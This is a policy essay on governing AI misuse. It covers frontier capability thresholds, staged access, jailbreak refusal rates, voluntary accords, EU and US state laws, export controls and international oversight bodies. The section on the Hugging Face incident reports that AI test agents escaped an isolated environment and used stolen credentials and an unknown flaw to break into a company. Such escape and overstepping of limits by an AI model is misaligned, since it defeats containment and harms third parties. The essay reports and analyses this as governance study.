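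On 1 September 2026 OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first model to do so under this process. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that too, and it found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file.

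Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August 2026 it was still working on the rewrite, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 version gives examples of safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, described in general terms what the safeguards had to prevent, and then judged them sufficient for release. It is unclear whether a general description satisfies the requirement to specify safeguards, and because OpenAI wrote that requirement, it also decided whether it had met it.

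### Anthropic's chemical and biological levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began in 2023 with what the company calls if-then commitments, which require it to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain level of ability. The current version, 3.4 (2026), also provides for regular risk reports and external review.

Two of the levels in Anthropic's safety policy concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. This is close to OpenAI's High level. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview had probably reached CB-1, partly because its specific advice saved even experts a lot of time.

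It is sensible to act on a probable conclusion here, because a company that waited for trial results would always be making decisions about its previous model. A trial with real novices would give the surest evidence, but trials are slow. By the time Hong and colleagues published theirs, the models they had tested were more than six months old.

Anthropic changed the definition of its CB-2 threshold, which covers novel weapons, in May 2026. The earlier wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic calls the change a clarification that better matches the danger it has in mind.

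On its face, though, the new threshold is harder to reach. A model could save a competent team years of work without being able to replace the best specialist in the world. Anthropic may still be right, if the old wording would have covered models that add little to what such teams can already do. But outsiders would need detailed test results to judge whether the change corrected the threshold or relaxed it, and developers have good reason to keep those results secret.

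### Controls on what customers do

The first everyday control is the usage policy, which customers accept when they open an account. This policy gives the developer a contractual right to close an account without proving a crime, which is useful when intent is hard to establish, as it was in the chikungunya case.

Closing an account achieves little if the customer can open another, as the operator in that case did. Identity checks are meant to prevent this. OpenAI proposes to judge its own checks by measures that include how many accounts testers can create before anyone notices and how quickly staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse).

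Classifiers can block a request or send it to a human reviewer. They have trouble with an attacker like GTG-1002, who splits an operation into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI has therefore made its safeguards for Astra better at connecting what a user does in different conversations. The model also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41 percent to 8.5 percent. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be slightly better than even (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests will fail every time and a good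 jailbreak may keep working. Even so, refusals aren't enough, and developers also need monitoring that responds to failed attempts before one succeeds.

Stricter safeguards also stop more legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but if a company's software calls the model automatically, the task will stop.

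Some developers publish threat reports after closing accounts, describing who misused their models, how they did it and sometimes how the company noticed. Much of the public evidence on AI misuse comes from these reports. Other developers can use them to look for the same pattern on their own platforms, and possible victims have a reason to check their systems. But each developer decides which cases to publish, so a year with few reports could mean little misuse, poor detection or legal caution about publishing.

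### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

When a model is dangerous enough, a developer can limit who uses it. In this approach, called staged access, the developer starts with a small group and admits more people as it gains confidence in the safeguards or as the world has time to prepare.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted partners, including large technology companies and banks, and announced in June 2026 that it had added another 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026). The case for limiting access first to trusted partners in cybersecurity is that the same ability serves attack and defence. If the companies that write and run important software get the model first, they can find and fix flaws before criminals have anything similar.

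If open-weight models stay only months behind, partners have only those months to find the flaws, write the fixes and get customers to install them. Organisations outside the group benefit when a partner repairs software they also use, but they can't use the model to check their own systems. A small hospital is more likely to be in this position than a bank. Each new partner also holds credentials that someone might steal, and a key to a restricted model would be worth far more to a thief than the one that ShinyHunters affiliates used.

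OpenAI planned to release Astra widely instead of restricting access to the whole model. Safeguards would block advanced cyber work, and OpenAI would lift some of these limits for approved users, starting with a small group of testers and then members of Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier of its access programme for security professionals. This arrangement lets millions of people who have no interest in hacking use the model for other work. But it also lets everyone, including criminals, interact with a Critical model, with only the safeguards separating them from its most dangerous abilities, whereas under Anthropic's arrangement an attacker must first get hold of an account.

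A second tier, Daybreak Red, is for authorised work that closely resembles an attack, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI says 588 of them were previously unknown. It planned to give all approved Red customers access within weeks.

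These numbers are a strong argument both for giving defenders the model and for keeping it from everyone else. OpenAI has added identity checks for users and makes the model check in with the company more often during risky work, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). But the programme has thousands of members, and the company must judge each one. Some security researchers complain instead that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and ask it anything.

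### Joint promises from 2023 to 2026

If one developer's restrictions lead customers to switch to its rivals, an obvious remedy is for all developers to promise the same restrictions. They have done so three times, always voluntarily.

Fifteen companies made the first set of promises to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). The second set came from an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The third is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

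| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed? | 15 companies, then Apple | 16 companies at first, including some from China, South Korea and the Gulf | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, with Trump |
| What did they promise? | To test models before release, protect their weights and share information about risks | To publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model whose severe risks they can't keep below their own thresholds | To monitor dangerous capabilities, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the controls |
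| Who checks? | No designated body | Mainly the companies, through public reports | An auditor and directors within each company's own arrangements |
| What follows a breach? | No set penalty | No set penalty | No legal penalty; Trump calls the Accord "morally binding" |

The Seoul promise was the most demanding because it included a commitment to stop. It probably changed little at the companies that were already ahead. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress, it pointed to its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, five months before the summit. The promise may have had more effect on companies that had no framework yet.

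The Accord provides for stronger checks, since an outsider is supposed to assess whether the controls work and report to a committee of directors. But its four layers of control don't include a capability threshold or a duty to withhold a dangerous model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also points out that the Accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company would therefore work with its own auditor, and might not rehire one that found too many problems.

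The Accord is also better suited to accidents than to misuse. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that signatories promise to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended". The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, which should help against criminals. But they would not stop a chief executive from using a model to track critics, or a government from ordering this, because the model would be behaving as intended.

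*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) makes the sharper criticism that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for breaking the agreement but didn't say what they would be. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning to launch an industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It could give auditors a common standard, but its independence would be doubtful if the companies that pay for it also write the standards.

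### Rules that developers can rewrite and users who can leave

Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, models could do little more than chat, and they now browse the web and run code. Under a fixed policy, developers would soon be testing for the wrong things. But between 24 February and 8 July 2026, Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect. At that pace, it may change a commitment about its next model before releasing that model.

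A developer can drop a risk from its own safety policy more easily than it can drop one that a legislature expects it to manage. In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework because the risk didn't meet the framework's new criteria for severe harm, and left political manipulation to its usage rules. Yet harmful manipulation is one of the risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from 2026 that aligns the company's practices with Californian and European law.

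The developer's freedom to interpret its rules may matter even more than its freedom to amend them. OpenAI's central test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. Two honest experts could disagree about whether Astra's 91.5 percent refusal rate meets the test, and the person who decides runs a company that earns money from the release. Developers might break their promises under such pressure, but they can often avoid breaking a rule by interpreting it generously.

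Even a developer that applies strict rules honestly can't stop a rejected user from turning to a rival or an open-weight model. Refusing access works best against people who need the leading model or lack the skill to run an open-weight model themselves.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are reasonable, but they become easier to meet as the rival becomes more reckless. Once a model with no safeguards is widely available, a second model with weak safeguards adds little risk and is still more protective than the first. The least careful developer could therefore lower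 the standard for the others, even if they all follow their own policies.

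## Binding national law

A statute binds reckless developers as well as careful ones. If the law made every frontier developer check its customers' identities, a customer who failed the check couldn't move to a competitor, and no company could drop the check because a rival had. A state can also fine a company, prosecute its managers, and force it to hand over documents or change its practices. No board, auditor or industry body has all of these powers.

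Hacking, extortion and making biological weapons are already crimes, whatever tools the criminal uses. But police often can't reach the criminals, especially those living in countries that protect them. The new laws therefore concentrate on developers, who are few and easy to find. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California.

### How the main legal tools act on misuse

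Disclosure laws require developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to an official. They don't stop an attack in progress, but an official who receives reports from every developer may notice that a group banned by one company has turned up at another. The laws also create a written record, and a developer that lies in it breaks the law even if nobody has been harmed.

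Auditors check whether that record is true. With access to staff and systems, they could discover that managers had switched off a safeguard for a favoured customer, which outsiders would never see. But they may miss an abuse that begins and ends between audits.

Licensing is stronger because the developer has to satisfy the state before it acts. Requiring a licence to release a model protects the public from misuse by customers. But the weights exist before release, so a thief can steal them and the company's own leaders can use the model in private. Requiring a licence to train would come early enough to deal with both risks. Before training, however, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do, so the regulator would mostly have to judge the developer's security and past conduct.

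The EU, California and New York don't require either kind of licence. China comes closer. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Those checks are largely about political content, and in any country the government of the day will use licensing power for its own purposes.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. If a criminal used a model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital could sue the model's developer for negligence. It would have to prove that the developer took too little care and that this caused the loss, and the developer would blame the criminal. If such claims succeeded, insurers would have a reason to inspect developers' safeguards before covering them. Liability is least useful for the worst cases, such as an engineered pandemic, because the damage could exceed what any company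 could pay, and damages beyond the point of bankruptcy give a company no further reason to take care.

Export controls limit who may receive a country's goods or technology, and in AI they mostly apply to chips. How strict they are depends on the officials who grant the licences. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to licensing records, the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had been delivered by then. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. In November the department moved to close another gap, which had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

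### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the broadest rules now in force for frontier models. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers of such models must test them for severe risks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models' weights and report serious incidents.

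Most leading developers have signed the Code of Practice, which spells out how to meet these duties. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A signatory has five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights.

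Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests and, if milder measures fail, order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, though it doesn't approve models in advance. These powers could work well against a company that neglects its safeguards. They offer little protection from governments, because the Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

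### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty if they don't follow it, without having to show that anyone was harmed. Previously, developers could break such promises freely. They still write their own frameworks and can change them, but they must publish any important change, with their reasons, within 30 days. SB 53 also protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a danger. Their reports may be the best chance of learning that a company's leaders are misusing a model.

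SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. This is a gap because a warning is most useful before the thief has used the model. The law also excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives developers less time to report an incident.

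| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers have the heaviest duties? | Those whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers, on similar thresholds |
| How soon must they report a serious incident? | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
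| Who can seek or impose a fine? | European Commission | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general |
| What is the highest fine? | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. A bill now before Congress would override it and its counterparts in California and New York with national rules, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

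Thresholds like these are easy to apply but can miss dangerous models. A company that copies a rival's abilities through distillation may need far less computing power than the rival did. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model and no revenue also escapes the heavier duties in California.

SB 53 doesn't require independent audits, but two California bills from 2025 proposed a system for them. SB 813 proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and an early version gave certified developers some protection from injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The liability protection was the most doubtful of these ideas. It would reward developers for getting certified but make it harder for victims to sue if the certifier had been careless.

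### A voluntary review and a compulsory licence

The federal government has no equivalent statute. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told officials to design a voluntary review. Developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The order rules out using the review as a basis for mandatory licensing.

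The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers will have limited ability to challenge that decision. The tests don't cover biology, so a model could help someone make a pathogen without qualifying for review. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, though it creates no new crime.

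Ten days later the government used a much stronger power. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person used its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. According to Gizmodo, the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off every user because it could not reliably check nationality that quickly. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

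The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check the company's account.

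Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a type of order that takes effect at once and without public consultation. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies that export chip technology to China, according to Just Security. Lawfare found the legal basis "facially plausible". But the law is unsettled on whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out.

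The department lifted the controls on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The government also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

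This episode leaves little doubt that a government can take a model off the market, since it took one evening, but it is much weaker evidence that this power prevents misuse. The order restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers that way, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while an honest foreign engineer lost access. The order also shut out cybersecurity defenders, and only a small group of American cybersecurity companies regained access to Mythos 5 before the end of the month.

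Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress to give the government a similar power over models that pose a catastrophic risk. Such a law could require officials to present evidence and let a judge review it. Waiting for that review would be dangerous if a model were helping someone build a weapon, so the law would probably need to allow a short-term emergency order before the hearing.

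### Will Congress override the states?

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption, but as of early December 2026 it hadn't done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Congressional leaders then left pre-emption out of that year's defence bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Lawmakers Unveil Defense Bill Without Spectrum Veto Language, AI Moratorium*, 2025).

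In December 2025, Trump tried to bypass Congress with an order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and denied some broadband money to states whose laws were "onerous". In March 2026, the administration asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws it considered burdensome, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

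Butler's point is sound, but political pressure can have some of the same effect. In early 2026, Utah legislators considered a frontier AI bill that would have required public safety plans and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the senate. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC says the replacement lacks many of the original's safety and testing requirements.

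The leading federal proposal began as a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate how companies build AI. Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into several bills and introduced its safety rules in July as the FRONTIER Act. That bill would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers.

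Trahan now wants the federal rules to be a minimum, so that stricter state laws remain in force. Obernolte hadn't agreed to her changes when Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but they will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto. A federal law that preserves California's rules therefore seems possible, but far from certain.

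### The Hugging Face incident and California's lawsuit

The Hugging Face incident was an unintended loss of control, but it has led to a major test of whether a state can hold a developer to its statements about safety. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. According to the complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

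Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) announced. On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company and its foundation in California, where he already supervises them under the 2025 restructuring agreement. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

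Bonta could bring the case without a law about AI because California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A company's public statement can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive people, and Bonta doesn't have to find a customer who lost money by believing it. OpenAI may not have had to describe its testing, but any description it gave had to be accurate. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping.

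The same reasoning applies to misuse. A mission to benefit all of humanity is probably too vague for a court to call it false. But OpenAI has also published precise figures, such as Astra's refusal rate in its cyber jailbreak tests. If a developer knowingly published a wrong figure like that, an attorney general could sue on the same ground. Developers may respond by saying less, but SB 53 limits this risk by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

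The state's second claim is that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community. This claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said. California argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The state's courts have accepted a nuisance claim against companies that promoted lead paint, so this one is worth taking seriously, but testing software is very different from lead paint in people's homes.

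OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

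Other states are using similar arguments about ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they concealed serious risks from the public (Fischer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). By mid-November, at least eight states had sued over harm to ChatGPT users.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on deceptive practices, has its own inquiry. An official confirmed to Reuters in September that it covers several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can impose an order and seek fines if the company breaks the order. The states also can't be sure of the FTC's support, since in July it sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws.

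### How large are the penalties?

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion and is responsible for 80 incidents, roughly the number in California's complaint. The table shows the highest fine under each law if every incident broke that law once and the developer were a single defendant.

| Law | Highest fine in this example | How long the developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
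| EU AI Act | 3% × $20 billion = $600 million | 11 days |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million + 79 × $3 million = $238 million | 4 days |
| California SB 53 | 80 × $1 million = $80 million | A day and a half |
| California Unfair Competition Law | 80 × $2,500 = $200,000 | 5 minutes |

These are maximums, and the fines under the two frontier laws would probably be much smaller. SB 53 penalizes a company for making a false statement, failing to file a required report or not following its own framework, and many of the 80 incidents may have involved none of these.

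The last figure could be much too low. California has asked for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so with two named defendants the total would be $400,000. A court might also count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, but the courts counted every piece of misleading material the company had circulated. If a judge counted each time OpenAI repeated a false assurance to the public, there could be far more than 80 violations.

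Even the EU's maximum fine might not deter a developer in a close race. If delaying a model would cost this company half a month's sales, about $830 million, releasing the model and paying the fine would be cheaper. The power to stop a company therefore matters more than the power to fine it. The Commission can order a model off the European market. Bonta has asked for a court order that would change how OpenAI operates, and for any profits it made from the alleged misconduct.

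### Cost, expertise and developers abroad

The industry's main objection is that dozens of different state laws would slow the whole economy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding them would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is tax revenue that the CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The estimate is also a poor guide to the cost of frontier safety laws, because it covers state AI laws in general, and California's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A single national standard would still save those companies some repeated paperwork.

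Regulation could also benefit large developers. An audit costs a small company a greater share of its income than it costs OpenAI, and the companies with the most lobbyists can shape the rules. Revenue thresholds protect small companies from the cost of audits but don't reduce the influence of lobbyists. The Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo told Saxena that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. That support could mean that the measures are sensible, or that they require little more than the developers already do. A rule strict enough to delay a model that a developer wanted to release would be better evidence that the industry hadn't captured the regulator.

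Regulators also struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification, argues that the technology changes faster than any law. It supports the FRONTIER Act's plan to license competing private verifiers and let them improve their methods (Fathom, 2026). Verifiers and developers would both be accountable for "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". That standard is about as vague as the one in OpenAI's own framework, but the developer would no longer be the only one to interpret it.

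Developers might choose the most lenient verifier, much as banks once shopped for favourable credit ratings. The government could revoke a bad verifier's licence, but it would need its own experts to identify bad verifiers. The June draft offered the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that would oversee the system, $100 million a year for three years. The developer in the example above earns that much in less than two days. Fathom itself wants the bill to let officials intervene before a catastrophe is imminent.

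Developers abroad are the hardest problem for any national law. The EU's rules apply to every company that offers its models in Europe, wherever it is based, and few large developers would want to give up that market. But the Commission has little power over a company that doesn't sell there, and anyone can download an open-weight model from a foreign website. Such models are only slightly behind closed ones in AISI's cyber tests, so strict rules in one country would probably delay many criminals by less than a year.

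Defenders can still use that delay. A national law can also reach the foreign developer's suppliers and customers, for example by controlling chips or by requiring domestic cloud companies to check who rents their machines. But it can't make another government inspect its developers, or stop that government from training a dangerous model for its own use.

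## An international oversight body or a joint project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that national rules may fail to protect even the country that passes them, because models that other countries don't regulate can harm it even if it regulates its own developers perfectly. Hackers can rent those models from abroad, and a pathogen made with a model's help would cross borders.

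One lax country can also weaken other countries' rules. A developer that finds its home country's safety tests too expensive could train its models in the lax country instead, and its competitors would use the move as an argument against the tests. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls such a country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven.

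National law is even less able to reassure a rival government. The American and Chinese governments might each accept tighter limits on their developers if the other did the same, but neither wants to be the only one. A government's report on its own companies won't convince the other that they are complying. If both sides let an outside body check compliance, each could keep to the limits without having to trust the other.

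Falling training costs are also a reason to reach an agreement soon. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $10 million in four years. An agreement that now needs only a few countries might then need dozens. For the same reason, an agreement, like a national law, would mostly give defenders more time.

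### Four kinds of international body

Most proposals copy an existing organisation. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals and sorts them into seven models. Ho and colleagues use four models, and the table compares these by which misusers each could help to stop.

| Body | Best-known precedent | Whom it could help to stop | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
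| Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Nobody directly, though it could warn governments of new dangers | Everyone, if governments ignore the warnings |
| Standards and inspection agency | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Criminal customers, thieves and company leaders in member countries | Governments that refuse inspectors or exempt their armed forces |
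| Body that spreads access | Gavi, the vaccine partnership | Criminals, if defenders get better tools | Members that misuse what they receive |
| Joint research project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Criminals and thieves, if the research improves safeguards | Whoever controls the project |

A scientific panel would try to establish what experts agree on. It could review the conflicting evidence on whether models help novices make biological weapons. Governments that accepted its conclusion would find it easier to agree on a capability threshold. The IPCC protects its independence by informing policymakers without recommending policies, and its scientists can reject government edits that contradict the underlying research.

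An AI panel modeled on the IPCC would have much less to work with. A recent IPCC assessment drew on about 14,000 scientific papers, and nearly two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC's creation. A few companies hold much of the best evidence on AI misuse and decide what to publish. If a report took a year to write, developers would also have already replaced the models it described.

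One way to organize inspection is the aviation model, in which an international agency checks whether each government regulates its own industry properly, and other countries can close their airspace to airlines from a country that fails. Maas and Villalobos describe a plan by Trager and colleagues to do the same for AI. Countries would put up trade barriers against any country without a certificate, and against products that contain its AI. Each government would keep its own inspectors, which would expose its developers' secrets to fewer foreigners but would be a poor safeguard against misuse by the government itself.

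Under the nuclear model, the agency's own staff inspect individual facilities. This would reveal more but meet more resistance from governments. The IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first inspection rules in 1961, became central to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and didn't get its strongest inspection powers until 1997. Belfield finds this history encouraging because a weak agency grew into a respected one. For AI it is at least as worrying, because that growth took 40 years and developers produce a new generation of models every year or two.

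The nuclear precedent is also weakest against the most powerful governments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors mainly check the countries that promised not to build any. A similar bargain for AI could leave the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, as the least inspected countries.

A body that spreads access to advanced AI could help prevent misuse by giving governments a reason to accept inspection. Ho and colleagues suggest offering the technology to countries that agree to regulate it strictly or to limit its military use. Stafford and Trager, whose work Maas and Villalobos summarise, argue that this should work best when one country is far ahead. A country with no hope of catching up gains more from a share of the leader's technology than from a race it will lose. China is probably too close to the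 United States for this to apply.

Such a body could also help defenders, such as hospitals in poor countries, that were left out when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. But it would have to vet its customers, as developers do now, and refusing a member government would be much more awkward than closing a private account.

Joint research is the least clear of these ideas, because people use "CERN for AI" for plans that have little in common. Ho and colleagues propose a project that would study only safety, using models borrowed from developers. LAION, a group that supports open-source AI, wants a publicly supervised supercomputer with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Miotti's proposal would create the world's only advanced AI facility and forbid large training runs elsewhere.

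These plans would affect misuse in different ways. Better safety research would strengthen everyone's safeguards, although it might draw researchers away from the companies that need them. An open-source supercomputer would give its results to everyone, including criminals. A monopoly would prevent company leaders from misusing their own frontier models, but it would give that power to the people who run the monopoly. CERN never had to choose between sharing its discoveries and restricting them, because they have little military value and are safe to publish.

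### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield combines several of these models in one plan. Each part gives companies or governments a reason to accept the next, and that reason is always access to the advanced chips that developers need for training.

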